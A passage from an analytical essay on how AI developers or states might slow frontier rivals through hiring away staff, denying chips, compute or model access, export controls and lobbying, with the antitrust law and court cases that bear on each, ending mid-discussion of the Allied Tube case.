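In the summer of 2025, eight engineers and executives left xAI, and nearly all joined OpenAI. xAI sued in September, accusing OpenAI of recruiting them to get its trade secrets. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* (2026) describes what each allegedly did. One engineer reportedly uploaded xAI's entire source code to a personal cloud account, and OpenAI later withdrew its job offer. Another allegedly copied files, including a recording of a meeting in which Musk discussed the company's plans. A third, after starting at OpenAI, tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres. Two were not accused of taking anything.

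Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026 because xAI had described its former employees' conduct but not OpenAI's. Two of them had exchanged encrypted messages with the same OpenAI recruiter around the time they allegedly took files. The complaint did not show that the recruiter had asked for the files or that OpenAI had used them. According to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026), xAI's lawyers argued that they could not get such evidence until OpenAI had to hand over its documents. Lin answered that the facts they already had did not make their theory plausible. She also rejected the argument that OpenAI was responsible as an employer, since the employees had not yet joined OpenAI when they allegedly took the files.

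xAI tried again in March with new details about the hiring process. On 15 June Lin dismissed the case for good. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026) reports her finding that asking an engineer about past projects, and working out where he would fit, was a routine part of recruiting. If that counted as encouraging theft, employers would risk a lawsuit whenever they asked candidates about their experience.

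Much of what a departing researcher knows is not in any file. She may remember that an expensive training method failed, and save her new employer months by telling it not to try that method. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* points out that, if xAI's suit against OpenAI had gone ahead, xAI would eventually have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. This would have been hard, because people can rarely tell from a finished model where its makers learned to build it.

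Knowledge of this kind makes hiring a poor way to slow the frontier. An employer that wants to slow a rival rather than overtake it could keep the recruit away from similar work and ask her nothing about her old job. Jostens instead questioned people who had come from Taylor and had some of them teach courses such as "Selling Against Taylor".

### What a developer can do to keep its staff

In much of the United States, an employer can ask its staff to sign a non-compete clause, a promise not to work for a competitor for some time after leaving. Courts usually enforce the clause if its length and area are reasonable. But in California, where most large AI companies are, the Business and Professions Code voids a contract to the extent that it stops anyone from practising a lawful profession, trade or business, with only a few exceptions. So Dana could generally leave one Californian developer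 and join another immediately, though she would still have to keep the first developer's secrets.

Developers also can't protect themselves by agreeing not to recruit from each other. US antitrust agencies treat such no-poach agreements as unlawful, and courts may hold them illegal per se, because they deny workers the better offers that competition would bring. An agreement between two companies not to recruit from each other's safety teams would probably be unlawful even if it was meant to help both stay careful, because they would still be competitors agreeing not to compete for staff. Each company would have to decide independently not to recruit from the other's safety team.

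A developer can still attract a rival's staff by being a better employer. It can pay more, or give its staff fewer reasons to fear what they are building.

### When a company hires the whole team

By 2026 American regulators were worrying about companies that hire whole teams. In a *reverse acquihire*, a large company hires a start-up's founders and researchers and licenses its technology without buying the rest of the business. In a ProMarket article, Hannah Pittock lists Microsoft's deal with Inflection, Google's with Character.AI and Windsurf, and Nvidia's with Groq. Inflection and its shareholders gave up any right to sue Microsoft over the hiring.

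Mark Meador, a member of the Federal Trade Commission, said in January 2026 that such deals could amount to "buy and kill, but for ultra-skilled labor". He was quoting a report that warned companies might hire talented people to keep them from rivals rather than to use their skills. Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026) reports that the commission's chairman was considering new guidance and that the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department called the deals a "red flag". The commission can investigate the deals even if the companies never reported them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Talent Acquisitions Can Face FTC Scrutiny Under Merger Laws* (2026). But the American Action Forum's *FTC Eyes Reverse Acquihires in AI Sector* argues that the deals let companies put new people to work much faster than an ordinary takeover would.

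Britain's competition authority had already decided that Microsoft's hiring of nearly all of Inflection's team, along with a licence to its technology, counted as a merger. It allowed the deal because Inflection was too small to put much competitive pressure on Microsoft. That reason would not apply if a frontier developer lost its core team in the same way.

Pittock goes further, arguing that in frontier AI a few researchers practically are the company, since the company can buy computing power and data from others. This argument fits a start-up like Inflection better than it fits Anthropic. Anthropic's shortage of computing power shows that researchers are not the only resource a large developer struggles to get.

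### When it pays to hire people a rival could use

*Startup Acquisitions* (Benkert, Letina and Liu, 2025) works out when a company would do this for profit. The model has two equal companies and a start-up in an unrelated market, so neither company needs to remove the start-up as a competitor. The start-up's team is worth more inside a company than at the start-up if it is a good match for that company, and less if it is a bad match. Whichever company gets the team becomes more efficient, at the other's expense. One company finds the start-up first and can make an offer before the other does.

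Suppose the company that finds it is a bad match. If it makes no offer, the other company will hire the team only if it is a good match. It follows from these assumptions that the first company should hire the team anyway if

chance that the rival is a good match × loss if the rival gets the team > loss from hiring the team.

If the team would cost the first company $10 million more than it was worth to that company, and the rival's gain from a good match with the team would cost the company $50 million, hiring the team pays whenever the chance of such a match is above 20%. Benkert and colleagues call this *talent hoarding*. It is more wasteful than buying up a useful patent, because a company can license a patent to its rival but can't do the same with staff, whom it doesn't own. They also find that hoarded staff may be more likely to lose their jobs in a recession.

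A ban on such deals would do the most good when the chance of a good match is moderate. Companies rarely bother to hoard teams when that chance is very low, and when it is very high, they can make good use of most of the teams they hire.

Kim (2007), in *Employee Poaching, Predatory Hiring, and Covenants Not to Compete*, considers an established company that tries to hire a key worker away from a newcomer, which can match the offer. If the newcomer loses the worker, it can continue with a less suitable replacement or close. Kim calls the hiring predatory if it would have been unprofitable had the newcomer stayed open, and finds that predatory hiring occurs only when the newcomer closes.

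To see why, suppose the established company earns 10 and the newcomer earns 4 before paying the worker, whose normal wage is 1. If losing her would ruin the newcomer, it will match any offer below 4, so the established company has to pay 4. With the newcomer gone, the established company earns 15, or 11 after paying her, compared with 9 before. But if the newcomer survived, the established company would earn perhaps 12, or 8 after paying her, so it would do better not to hire her. Kim adds that when the newcomer can't tell how well the worker suits the established company, it may close too readily, because even if she suits the established company badly, that company can pretend to be a strong competitor.

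The two models differ mainly in how much the rival knows. A company can cheaply hire a team that its rival has not yet discovered, but it must outbid the rival for people the rival already employs and values. With several developers near the frontier, ruining one would not give the hirer a monopoly, so the hirer would have little chance of earning the money back. Anyone who wants to slow a developer by hiring may therefore do better to approach the people that developer is likely to recruit next.

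A safety-motivated company would count the harm to the public as well as its own losses, so it would pay to keep staff from a rival more often than these models predict. The rival may do the same if each company believes it is the safer one. They would then bid against each other for the same engineers, which would raise the engineers' pay sharply but might not slow either company.

### Did the losing developers slow down?

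The departures of 2025 do not clearly show that hiring can slow a frontier developer. Meta recruited several researchers from OpenAI that summer and also hired the head of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data. OpenAI was still at or near the top of the rankings more than a year later, though it might have been further ahead if its researchers had stayed. Meta had reached the frontier by October 2026. The hiring may have helped, but Meta was also spending enormous sums on computers.

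The xAI departures are just as hard to interpret. In November 2026 the leading models came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, not xAI. But both xAI and OpenAI had changed a lot since the summer of 2025, and the eight people who left were a small part of either company's staff.

The clearest effects are on small companies. Windsurf, which made programming tools, remained in business after its founders and part of its research team went to Google in 2025. Inflection had also remained in business after most of its staff went to Microsoft. Pittock argues that such a start-up stops being an independent competitor, even if some of the staff later leave their new employer. Neither company was at the frontier, so these deals are weaker evidence about how to delay a leading developer.

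A rough calculation suggests why size matters so much. If a company's progress is proportional to its research staff, the time it loses is the share of staff who leave multiplied by the time needed to replace them. Universal Analytics lost five of its six key people, and replacements took two years to train, so it could have lost about 20 months of work. A developer that loses 2% of its researchers and replaces them within a year would lose about a week of work.

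The calculation will be wrong if a few of those people matter far more than the rest. It also leaves out the months that their knowledge saves the new employer. When the leading developers are only weeks apart, moving a few important people from one to another may change which developer leads without slowing progress at the frontier.

### Taking the safety staff

Hiring away a rival's safety researchers may make it less careful without slowing it down. Fewer people will test its models, and fewer will argue inside the company for holding one back. In the earlier invented example, each month of delay lowered the risk of disaster by half a percentage point. If losing its safety team raised a developer's risk from 10% to 13%, offsetting the increase would take six months of delay.

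Hiring away a rival's safety researchers could cause some delay. Pittock counts people who can solve alignment problems, which involve getting a model to do what its makers intend, among the few experts a frontier developer depends on. A model that ignores instructions is hard to sell, so a company that lost those experts might have to postpone a release. A company that had promised to release only what its safety team had tested might also have to wait, but it could instead relax the promise, which would be easier once the people most likely to object had left.

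Campaigners who urge a company's whole staff to resign face a similar problem, because the employees they persuade will probably be the ones who worry most about AI. If only those employees leave, the company loses its most cautious people and replaces them with people whom the same warnings did not deter. A campaign would do less damage if it focused on the staff who make the models more capable and did not target the safety team.

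Sometimes a safety researcher should leave anyway. Her employer may ignore her work and use her presence to reassure the public, or she may be able to do more good elsewhere. If a competitor hires her and moves her to product work, it has made its rival less careful and gained nothing for safety. If it lets her continue her research and publishes the results, her old employer can still use them. An independent evaluator may be better still, especially if developers give evaluators the access that Amodei proposed in September 2026, because she could then keep examining her former employer's models without depending on it for her salary.

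## Denying a rival chips, computing power or model access

A supplier can cut off a developer's computing power without persuading anyone who works there, because the supplier decides where its chips and computers go. Hiring away the developer's engineers, by contrast, requires their agreement.

### Why computing power is easy to withhold

Very few companies can make AI chips. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) explains that the chips contain billions of transistors, need some of the world's most sophisticated factories, and depend on a special kind of memory that is also scarce. Nvidia designs most of the chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes most of them, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print their finest circuits. Developers that rent computers mostly use Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Google builds its own frontier models,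 Amazon has invested in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

A developer that loses a large supplier can't replace it quickly, because a chip factory takes years to build and a big data centre often takes more than a year. Frontier training projects are also probably easy for outsiders to see and disrupt, because they need many thousands of advanced chips (Barnett and Scher, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, 2025).

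Scarcity also limits what a refusal can achieve. While demand for chips exceeds supply, any chips one developer loses will go to another, often a direct competitor. Frontier developers as a group lose computing power only if the chips sit idle, go to other uses, or never get made.

| Route | Example | Main limit in US law |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing to sell | A cloud company turns a developer away | Monopoly law, if the seller dominates its market |
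| Buying up supply | A developer orders more chips than it can use | Monopoly law, if the buyer sells at a loss and can later earn it back |
| Exclusive contract | A developer pays a memory maker not to supply others | The law on agreements, if the contract closes off much of the market |
| Export control | A government forbids sales to a country or company | The export statutes and the courts |

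### Refusing to sell

Under the Supreme Court's *Colgate* decision (1919), American companies may generally choose their customers, provided they aren't trying to create or keep a monopoly.

The best-known exception is *Aspen Skiing* (1985). The Aspen Skiing Company owned three of the four ski mountains at Aspen, Colorado, and for years had sold a joint ticket with Highlands, which owned the fourth. In 1978 it ended the arrangement, and it refused to sell Highlands its lift tickets even at the public price. Highlands' share of the local market fell from about 20% to 11% in four years. The Supreme Court upheld an award of $7.5 million to Highlands. The larger company had given up profitable sales and annoyed its own customers to weaken a competitor, and it had no convincing business reason for doing so.

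The Court has since discouraged similar claims. In *Trinko* (2004), a customer of AT&T complained that Verizon, which controlled New York's local telephone network, gave poor service to competitors that needed to use it. The Court rejected the claim and placed *Aspen Skiing* at or near the limit of the law. It reasoned that companies would invest less if they had to share what they built, and that judges are badly placed to set the terms of sharing. Verizon had also never chosen to deal with these competitors, whereas the ski company had ended a profitable arrangement.

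A supplier of computing power therefore runs little legal risk unless it has a monopoly and drops a competitor it used to serve. No cloud company is dominant enough to face much of this risk. Nvidia might have a monopoly in AI chips, but most AI developers buy from it rather than compete with it, so cutting one off would not protect its market position.

A dominant supplier that also built frontier models would have a harder time defending a decision to cut off a rival. Even if its only motive were safety, it would be giving up profitable sales, and a court might treat that as evidence of a plan to weaken the rival.

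### Cutting off access to a model

Developers can also refuse to let others use their models. In June 2025 Anthropic withdrew most of its Claude 3.x models from Windsurf, a maker of programming tools, with less than a week's notice. Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan said the main reason was reports that OpenAI was buying Windsurf, and that "it would be odd for us to be selling Claude to OpenAI" (The Decoder, *Anthropic cuts Claude access for Windsurf after OpenAI's $3B takeover news*, 2025). He also mentioned a shortage of computing power. Windsurf replied that it had always been willing to pay for the capacity. Nobody had confirmed the purchase at the time (van Klinken, *Windsurf, acquired by OpenAI, gets the cold shoulder from Anthropic*, 2025), and it never took place.

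Like Highlands, Windsurf was a paying customer whose supplier also competed with it. But Anthropic had no monopoly, and Windsurf offered its users Google's Gemini at a discount instead. A shortage of computers is also an ordinary business reason for dropping a customer. Kaplan did not say that Windsurf or OpenAI was dangerous, so this was a commercial decision, whatever Anthropic's general views on safety.

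On 1 August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had revoked OpenAI's access to Claude, after finding that OpenAI's engineers were using Anthropic's programming tool before the launch of GPT-5. Anthropic's terms forbid customers from using Claude to build a competing product. According to *Claude API Controversy* (Crouse, 2025), OpenAI replied that testing other companies' systems is standard practice and helps to improve safety. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests. OpenAI released GPT-5 within a week, so it can't have lost much time.

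The exception for safety tests is worth keeping in any such cut-off, because developers that test each other's models can spot dangers the maker missed. They also learn how far their rivals have progressed, which makes mutual restraint easier in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

Anthropic gave a safety reason for its third cut-off. In September 2025 it barred companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms from China or other places it does not serve. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that governments could force such companies to share data or help intelligence services. It adds that the companies might use Claude to develop their own AI and "to compete globally with trusted technology companies" in the United States and allied countries. So the announcement combines a fear of misuse with a wish to hold back competitors.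 An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the ban would cost the company hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue. That loss is some evidence that the safety concern is sincere, though a company might also accept it to slow its competitors.

OpenAI started blocking users in China from its programming interface in July 2024. By 2026 American developers were mainly worried about *distillation*, or training one model on another's answers. In September, Osmonbekov (2026) reported in *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens, Chinese AI labs are tightening* that US agencies had accused six Chinese companies of training on American models. Analysts told Osmonbekov that this was not the only explanation for the companies' progress. Two months later, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, the American developers and the government moved to cut off both distillation and the supply of chips.

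Losing access to a rival's model should hurt a follower much more than a leader. OpenAI had its own models to work with, but a company that learns mainly from better models will struggle without them. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) think distillation deserves particular attention because it plausibly contributes a lot to Chinese models and is easier to stop than other sources of help. A state can also force a developer to withdraw a model, as the US government's intervention over two Claude models in June 2026 showed.

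### Buying up the supply

A developer can deny a rival chips by buying them first. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman explained how a company can profit by driving up the price of something that both it and its rivals need. The company gains if the price of its own product rises by more than its costs do.

Suppose a developer called Alta sells 100 units of AI service at $10 each. Each unit costs it $6, so it makes a $400 profit. Alta owns most of its computers, but its smaller rivals rent all of theirs. Alta then rents far more machines than it needs, which drives up the rent. Its own cost rises by $1 a unit, to $7, while its rivals' costs rise by $3 a unit. The rivals cut their output, and the market price rises to $12. If Alta still sells 100 units, it makes a $500 profit.

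One way to tell whether a purchase like this is an attack is to ask whether it would have been profitable if it had not hurt the rivals. Alta's purchase would not have been. If the rivals had carried on as before, the price would have stayed at $10 and Alta would have earned only $300. Alta recovered the $100 it spent on machines it didn't need only because its rivals produced less.

Salop and Scheffman's theory differs from the usual account of predatory pricing, in which a firm first loses money to ruin its rivals and then raises prices. Alta never makes a loss, and its rivals don't have to close.

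Under American antitrust law, a plaintiff who accuses a company of overbuying supplies to hurt competitors must prove that the company paid so much that it sold its own products below cost, and that it would probably earn the losses back later. The Supreme Court set this test unanimously in 2007, in a case about alder logs. Weyerhaeuser, a timber company, bought about 65% of the alder logs in its part of the Pacific Northwest. Ross-Simmons, a sawmill that closed in 2001, accused it of paying too much and buying more logs than it needed so that smaller mills would run short. A jury's award came to about $79 million after tripling, but the Court overturned it because companies that compete for supplies normally bid up their price, and it did not want to discourage them.

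If a court applied the *Weyerhaeuser* test to Alta, Alta would win, because its $12 price is above its $7 cost. A safety-motivated actor that bought chips and locked them in a warehouse would probably win too, because although it would lose a great deal of money, it would have no prospect of earning it back.

The main difficulty with buying up chips would be the expense. At an assumed $30,000 each, 100,000 chips cost $3 billion. Five large technology companies spent more than $400 billion on equipment and buildings in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures cited by ABC News, so even that purchase would barely reduce the supply. Higher prices would also encourage manufacturers to make more chips. The actor would gain some time before new factories opened, but could then face a larger supply than before.

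It is hard to tell whether a real AI company's purchase would have made business sense without the harm to rivals. In October 2025 OpenAI signed letters of intent with Samsung and SK Hynix that aimed for up to 900,000 wafers of memory chips a month, about two-fifths of world output by press estimates. Other buyers had good reason to fear a shortage. But OpenAI was planning enormous data centres, and if it could fill them, the order made sense regardless of its effect on rivals. Idle chips do not prove a bad motive either. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that autumn that his company might have chips it could not plug in because it lacked buildings with enough power. It would be better evidence if a company kept ordering chips after it knew it couldn't use them, or if its internal messages discussed a rival's shortage.

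### Paying a supplier to turn others away

Paying a supplier not to sell to a rival may be cheaper than buying everything the supplier makes. Early in the twentieth century Alcoa, then the only American maker of new aluminium, had contracts in which power companies agreed not to supply electricity to other aluminium makers. Making aluminium, like training a model, takes a great deal of electricity. The government sued, and a court order cancelled the promises in 1912. Salop later used the contracts as an example of raising rivals' costs, but John Lopatka and Paul Godek argued in 1992 that they could not have done much harm because competitors had plenty of other power.

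In the *Alcoa* case of 1945, Judge Learned Hand criticised the company for "doubling and redoubling its capacity" before anyone else could enter the market. Under that reasoning, a dominant AI developer would break antitrust law by building data centres ahead of demand, even if it used them all. Modern courts have been reluctant to go that far because expansion usually lowers prices. The *Alcoa* judges did accept a finding that the company had not bought ore and water power merely to keep them from others, so the motive for a purchase already mattered in 1945.

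Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies to exclusive contracts because they are agreements. The Clayton Act, another antitrust law, also covers exclusive contracts for goods such as chips. Courts normally uphold these contracts unless they close off a large part of the market for a long time. A contract is usually safe if it covers less than about a third of the supply or if either side can soon end it.

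A developer that reserves an entire new data centre for itself is therefore unlikely to have a legal problem, because it needs the machines and its rivals can rent others. A contract that let the supplier serve anyone except one named developer would be much harder to justify. A developer that fears a particular rival might want such a clause, but a jury would probably see it as an attack on that rival.

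An exclusive supply contract can also constrain the developer. Until January 2025, Microsoft had the sole right to supply OpenAI with cloud computing, which gave it influence over how fast OpenAI could grow. A supplier worried about a developer could use such a contract to slow it by taking longer to build computing capacity, without refusing anything outright.

### Export controls

States can withhold far more computing power than any company can. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. These rules mostly apply to a country's companies as a group, but the government can also restrict sales to a single company. In January 2025 it put the Chinese developer Zhipu on its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a licence before selling to a listed company. This is a clear case of targeted slowing, although Zhipu still released a strong new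 model, GLM-4.5, six months later.

The government had its own military reasons for the controls, but some developers have pressed it to tighten them. Amodei's essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* urged democracies to share chips and chipmaking machines among themselves and deny them to adversaries. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) noted that Amodei had called for technological sanctions on China, particularly after the success of DeepSeek, a Chinese competitor.

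US rules on chip exports have changed often. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, after protests from industry and allies. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older chip, with 25% of the proceeds going to the US government. In January 2026 officials began to consider licences for such chips case by case. Sales of the most advanced chips remained banned.

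A new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes its main provisions:

- **Renting.** A seller needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, anywhere in the world. The threshold equals roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far fewer than a frontier training run requires. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.
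- **Transit countries.** Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, with an exception for American-owned buyers.
- **Manufacturing.** Chip factories must check more carefully whether an outside designer's chips are really advanced AI chips.
- **The Diffusion Rule.** The government formally repealed most of it.

Until then, a Chinese developer could legally rent many of the chips it could not buy, as long as they were abroad. The Associated Press's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the government issued the rule amid a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China.

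### How far the controls have delayed Chinese developers

Nobody has measured the delay directly, because nobody knows how Chinese developers would have done with all the chips they wanted. The available estimates compare either computing power or models.

Parrack's *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (October 2026) puts America's advantage in AI computing power at about nine to one. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December, projects how far total American capacity would exceed, under each of two policies, the capacity Chinese firms can use, including machines they rent.

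| US policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chipmaking expands slowly | 2030, if it expands fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let Chinese firms rent through American clouds | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Tighten the controls and enforce them | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

The gap between models is much narrower. In early 2026, Epoch AI calculated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A reply to Abu Baker (2026) in *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* pointed out that the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, released on 23 October 2026, was six months behind, because an American model had first beaten its Epoch AI score on 23 April.

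Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that pace, a ninefold gap equals about a year and a half of growth. If Chinese models are only six months behind, their developers have made up about a year through more efficient methods, distillation, smuggled or rented chips, or a larger share of machines devoted to training. This is a rough calculation, and the real figure could be quite different because national totals are a poor guide to any one company's training runs.

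Even the six months can't all be due to the controls. Chinese developers were already behind in 2022, and some might have stayed behind even with unlimited chips. Reports about particular companies are better evidence of delay. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had postponed a model after failing to train it on chips from Huawei, China's leading chip designer. EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026) reports that Tencent announced in November that its next model would be late, and that Alibaba expected slower growth in its cloud business until 2028.

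The tighter rules may widen the gap. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put it at up to nine months, and Parekh expected the American lead, then three to six months, to grow to nine. That would add three to six months of delay, but the forecast was made when the rules were less than two weeks old.

### What the delay is for

Slowing Chinese developers widens the American lead but does not delay the most advanced AI, so it lowers the risk only if the leaders use the time to be more careful. Rhodium Group describes similar reasoning among supporters of strict controls, who think that AI may soon build its own successors without human help, and that this is dangerous enough to justify limits on the pace of development. They believe the United States can accept such limits only if China slows down too.

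Others think the existing American lead leaves room for a pause. Abu Baker argues that American companies could stop for a month without losing it. tilmanr and Schaeffer say that how the gap would change if the Americans slowed down matters more than its current size. Chinese developers would keep whatever progress they make with their own chips, staff and data, but would have fewer new American models to learn from.

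Amodei's own argument is mainly about power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares a country three years behind in AI to medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines, and he warns that autocracies could use AI to make repression permanent. This argument would make even a very careful Chinese developer a proper target, because the fear is about the government that could command it. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) objects that Amodei asserts this danger more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard argues that factories, energy and alliances also decide wars, and asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI strong enough to make them irrelevant.

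### Smuggling and home-made chips

The Megaspeed affair shows how companies can get round the controls. *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (McGuire, 2026) recounts that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, about three weeks after the United States banned sales to Chinese-owned companies everywhere and four days after Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singapore firm. It had almost no money and no customers. It then won a commitment from Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and bought billions' worth of chips without a licence.

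Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, admitted to Congress in December 2026 that some of the company's chips had ended up in China, but said that Nvidia had not known (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). McGuire says that nobody has established how many chips reached China, and that the rules still let Chinese firms inside the United States buy them. Because of these failures, China has never faced the controls at full strength, which makes the policy hard to judge.

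Huang and others in the industry argue that China will become self-sufficient in chips sooner if it can't rely on American supply, an objection that better enforcement would not answer. Nvidia has a commercial interest in this argument because it wants to sell to China. Rhodium Group projects a five-to-one American advantage in 2030 if the United States tightens the controls and Chinese chipmaking expands fast, and the same advantage if the United States lets Chinese firms rent and Chinese chipmaking expands slowly. So if the controls caused the faster expansion, they would not have increased the American advantage in 2030, though they would have widened the gap in the meantime. However, China was already trying to replace American chips and may continue whatever the United States sells it.

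To make this harder, Congress is considering the MATCH Act, which would restrict exports of chipmaking machines, including a type that ASML makes. Another bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would put the ban on Nvidia's Blackwell chips into law for at least 18 months. McGuire expects both to pass by the end of the year.

### Trust, and who gains

Controls may make it harder to reach the agreements that would reduce the risk most, such as the one with authoritarian governments that Amodei proposed in September. After four years of US restrictions on their companies, Chinese officials may suspect that any proposed limit is another way to hold them back. The United States could also offer to relax the controls in return for inspections. But Trump has treated them partly as a matter of trade and diplomacy. The Associated Press reports that he suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions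 on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China.

The controls also harm people who endanger nobody, such as a Chinese university that needs the same chips as a frontier developer, or a data centre in Malaysia with no Chinese customers. Harming them has to be justified as the lesser evil.

Anthropic's opponents have noticed that it stands to gain from controls on its Chinese competitors. Rhodium Group reports that David Sacks, who has advised Trump on technology, described Huang's brief departure from Nvidia in November as a victory for Anthropic's "safetyist" allies.

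Amodei has asked for limits on Anthropic as well as on China, which makes the safety motive easier to believe. But Congress may tighten the chip controls without ever limiting the pace of American developers. Chinese companies would then fall further behind while the frontier advanced as fast as before, and Anthropic would gain a commercial advantage without the public getting the pause that was supposed to justify it.

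## Lobbying, lawsuits and complaints against a rival

Anthropic does not break US antitrust law when it asks Congress to tighten chip controls on its Chinese competitors, even if it hopes to profit from the controls. *Petitioning immunity* protects sincere appeals to government from antitrust liability, including those meant to hurt a rival. It covers lobbying, complaints to regulators and lawsuits, whether companies act alone or together.

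### The railroads and the truckers

The immunity comes from the US Supreme Court's decision in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight, Inc.* (1961), usually called *Noerr*. After the Second World War, truckers were taking long-distance heavy freight from the railroads, which depended on it to survive. Twenty-four railroads hired a public relations firm to campaign for state laws on the weight and taxation of heavy trucks, and for stricter enforcement of existing laws. The firm produced much of the material but presented it as the spontaneous opinion of independent people and civic groups. Pennsylvania's governor vetoed a bill that would have allowed heavier trucks, and the truckers sued.

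The trial judge found that the railroads had wanted only to destroy the truckers as competitors, and that their method was to take "a dramatic fragment of truth" and distort it by repetition. The Supreme Court ruled for the railroads anyway. It reasoned that a law restricting trucks is an act of government, and the Sherman Act covers only private acts. It added that legislators need to hear what people want, that the Constitution protects people's right to tell them, and that a ban on self-interested lobbying would silence many of those who know most about an industry. The Court called the deception, which the truckers had also used, reprehensible, but said that the Sherman Act regulates business, not politics.

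Antitrust law would not stop an AI developer from running a misleading campaign for a law that would ruin a competitor, though the competitor might be able to sue for defamation. Three developers may also jointly ask Congress to stop a reckless fourth, even if an agreement among themselves to shun it would be legally risky. But they may not jointly refuse to do business with it until Congress acts. In 1990 the Supreme Court held that lawyers in Washington, D.C., had no antitrust immunity when they jointly refused to defend more poor clients until the city raised their fees, even though they wanted the city to change its law.

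### When an appeal is a sham

An appeal has no immunity if it is a sham, meaning that it only pretends to seek government action and is really a direct attack on a competitor's business. The US Supreme Court set out how to recognise a sham lawsuit in *Professional Real Estate Investors* (1993). A hotel in Palm Springs had rented films on videodisc to its guests. Eight film studios sued it for breach of copyright and lost. The studios also licensed films to hotels through a competing cable system, and the hotel argued that their suit had been a sham. The Court said that a lawsuit is a sham only if it meets both parts of a test:

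1. The suit is objectively baseless, so that no reasonable litigant could realistically expect to win.
2. Whoever brought it was trying to hurt a competitor through the legal process itself, for instance through its cost and delay, rather than through the result.

Judges consider motive only if the suit was baseless. The studios' suit was not baseless, because other courts had sided with copyright owners in similar cases, so it made no difference whether the studios had cared about winning or could have won enough to justify the cost.

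This protects some very aggressive litigation. A developer might spend $5 million on a lawsuit that could win it only $2 million, because defending the suit would cost its rival $20 million and distract the rival's managers for a year. The suit makes financial sense only as a way to harm the rival, but it would probably still be immune if the legal claim was reasonable.

Companies have less freedom if they bring one baseless case after another, or mislead a court or agency that is deciding a case. In *California Motor Transport* (1972), trucking companies allegedly joined forces to oppose their competitors' applications for operating rights, including in rehearings and appeals. The US Supreme Court allowed the competitors to sue.

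### Safety standards aimed at one competitor

Private organisations write many safety standards, and companies that misuse those standards against a competitor can't count on petitioning immunity. In 1971 a newcomer called Hydrolevel won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, the leading maker of devices that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water runs low. Hydrolevel's device had a short delay so that bubbles and surges would not trigger it.

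A vice-president of McDonnell & Miller was also vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (Hoke, 2011) recounts how the vice-president and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society whether a device with a delay met the code. Another McDonnell & Miller executive signed it. The society did not know who had drafted the letter and gave it to the chairman to answer. He replied on the society's letterhead that such devices gave "no positive assurance" that the water would stay at a safe level.

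McDonnell & Miller's salesmen showed the reply to customers. The society later issued a correction, but many customers still believed that Hydrolevel's device broke the code, and the company went bankrupt. Hydrolevel had sued after the vice-president's role came out at a Senate hearing. McDonnell & Miller and the chairman's employer settled for $800,000 in total, while the society kept fighting the case and had to pay $4.5 million. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc v. Hydrolevel Corporation* (1982), the US Supreme Court held the society responsible for volunteers who appeared to speak for it. Although 46 states had adopted the boiler code, the society was a private body, so a letter to it was not an appeal to government.

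The steel companies in *Allied Tube* (1988) had a better safety argument. They made conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, and a competitor had begun selling a plastic version. The US Supreme Court accepted that fears of plastic conduit giving off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire had a scientific basis. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, another private body, was due to vote on adding plastic conduit to its electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law.

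The steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, and spent more than $100,000 on the recruits' fees and expenses. One recruit was a sales director's wife. Organisers with walkie-talkies told the group where to sit and when to vote, and none of the recruits spoke in the debate. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390.

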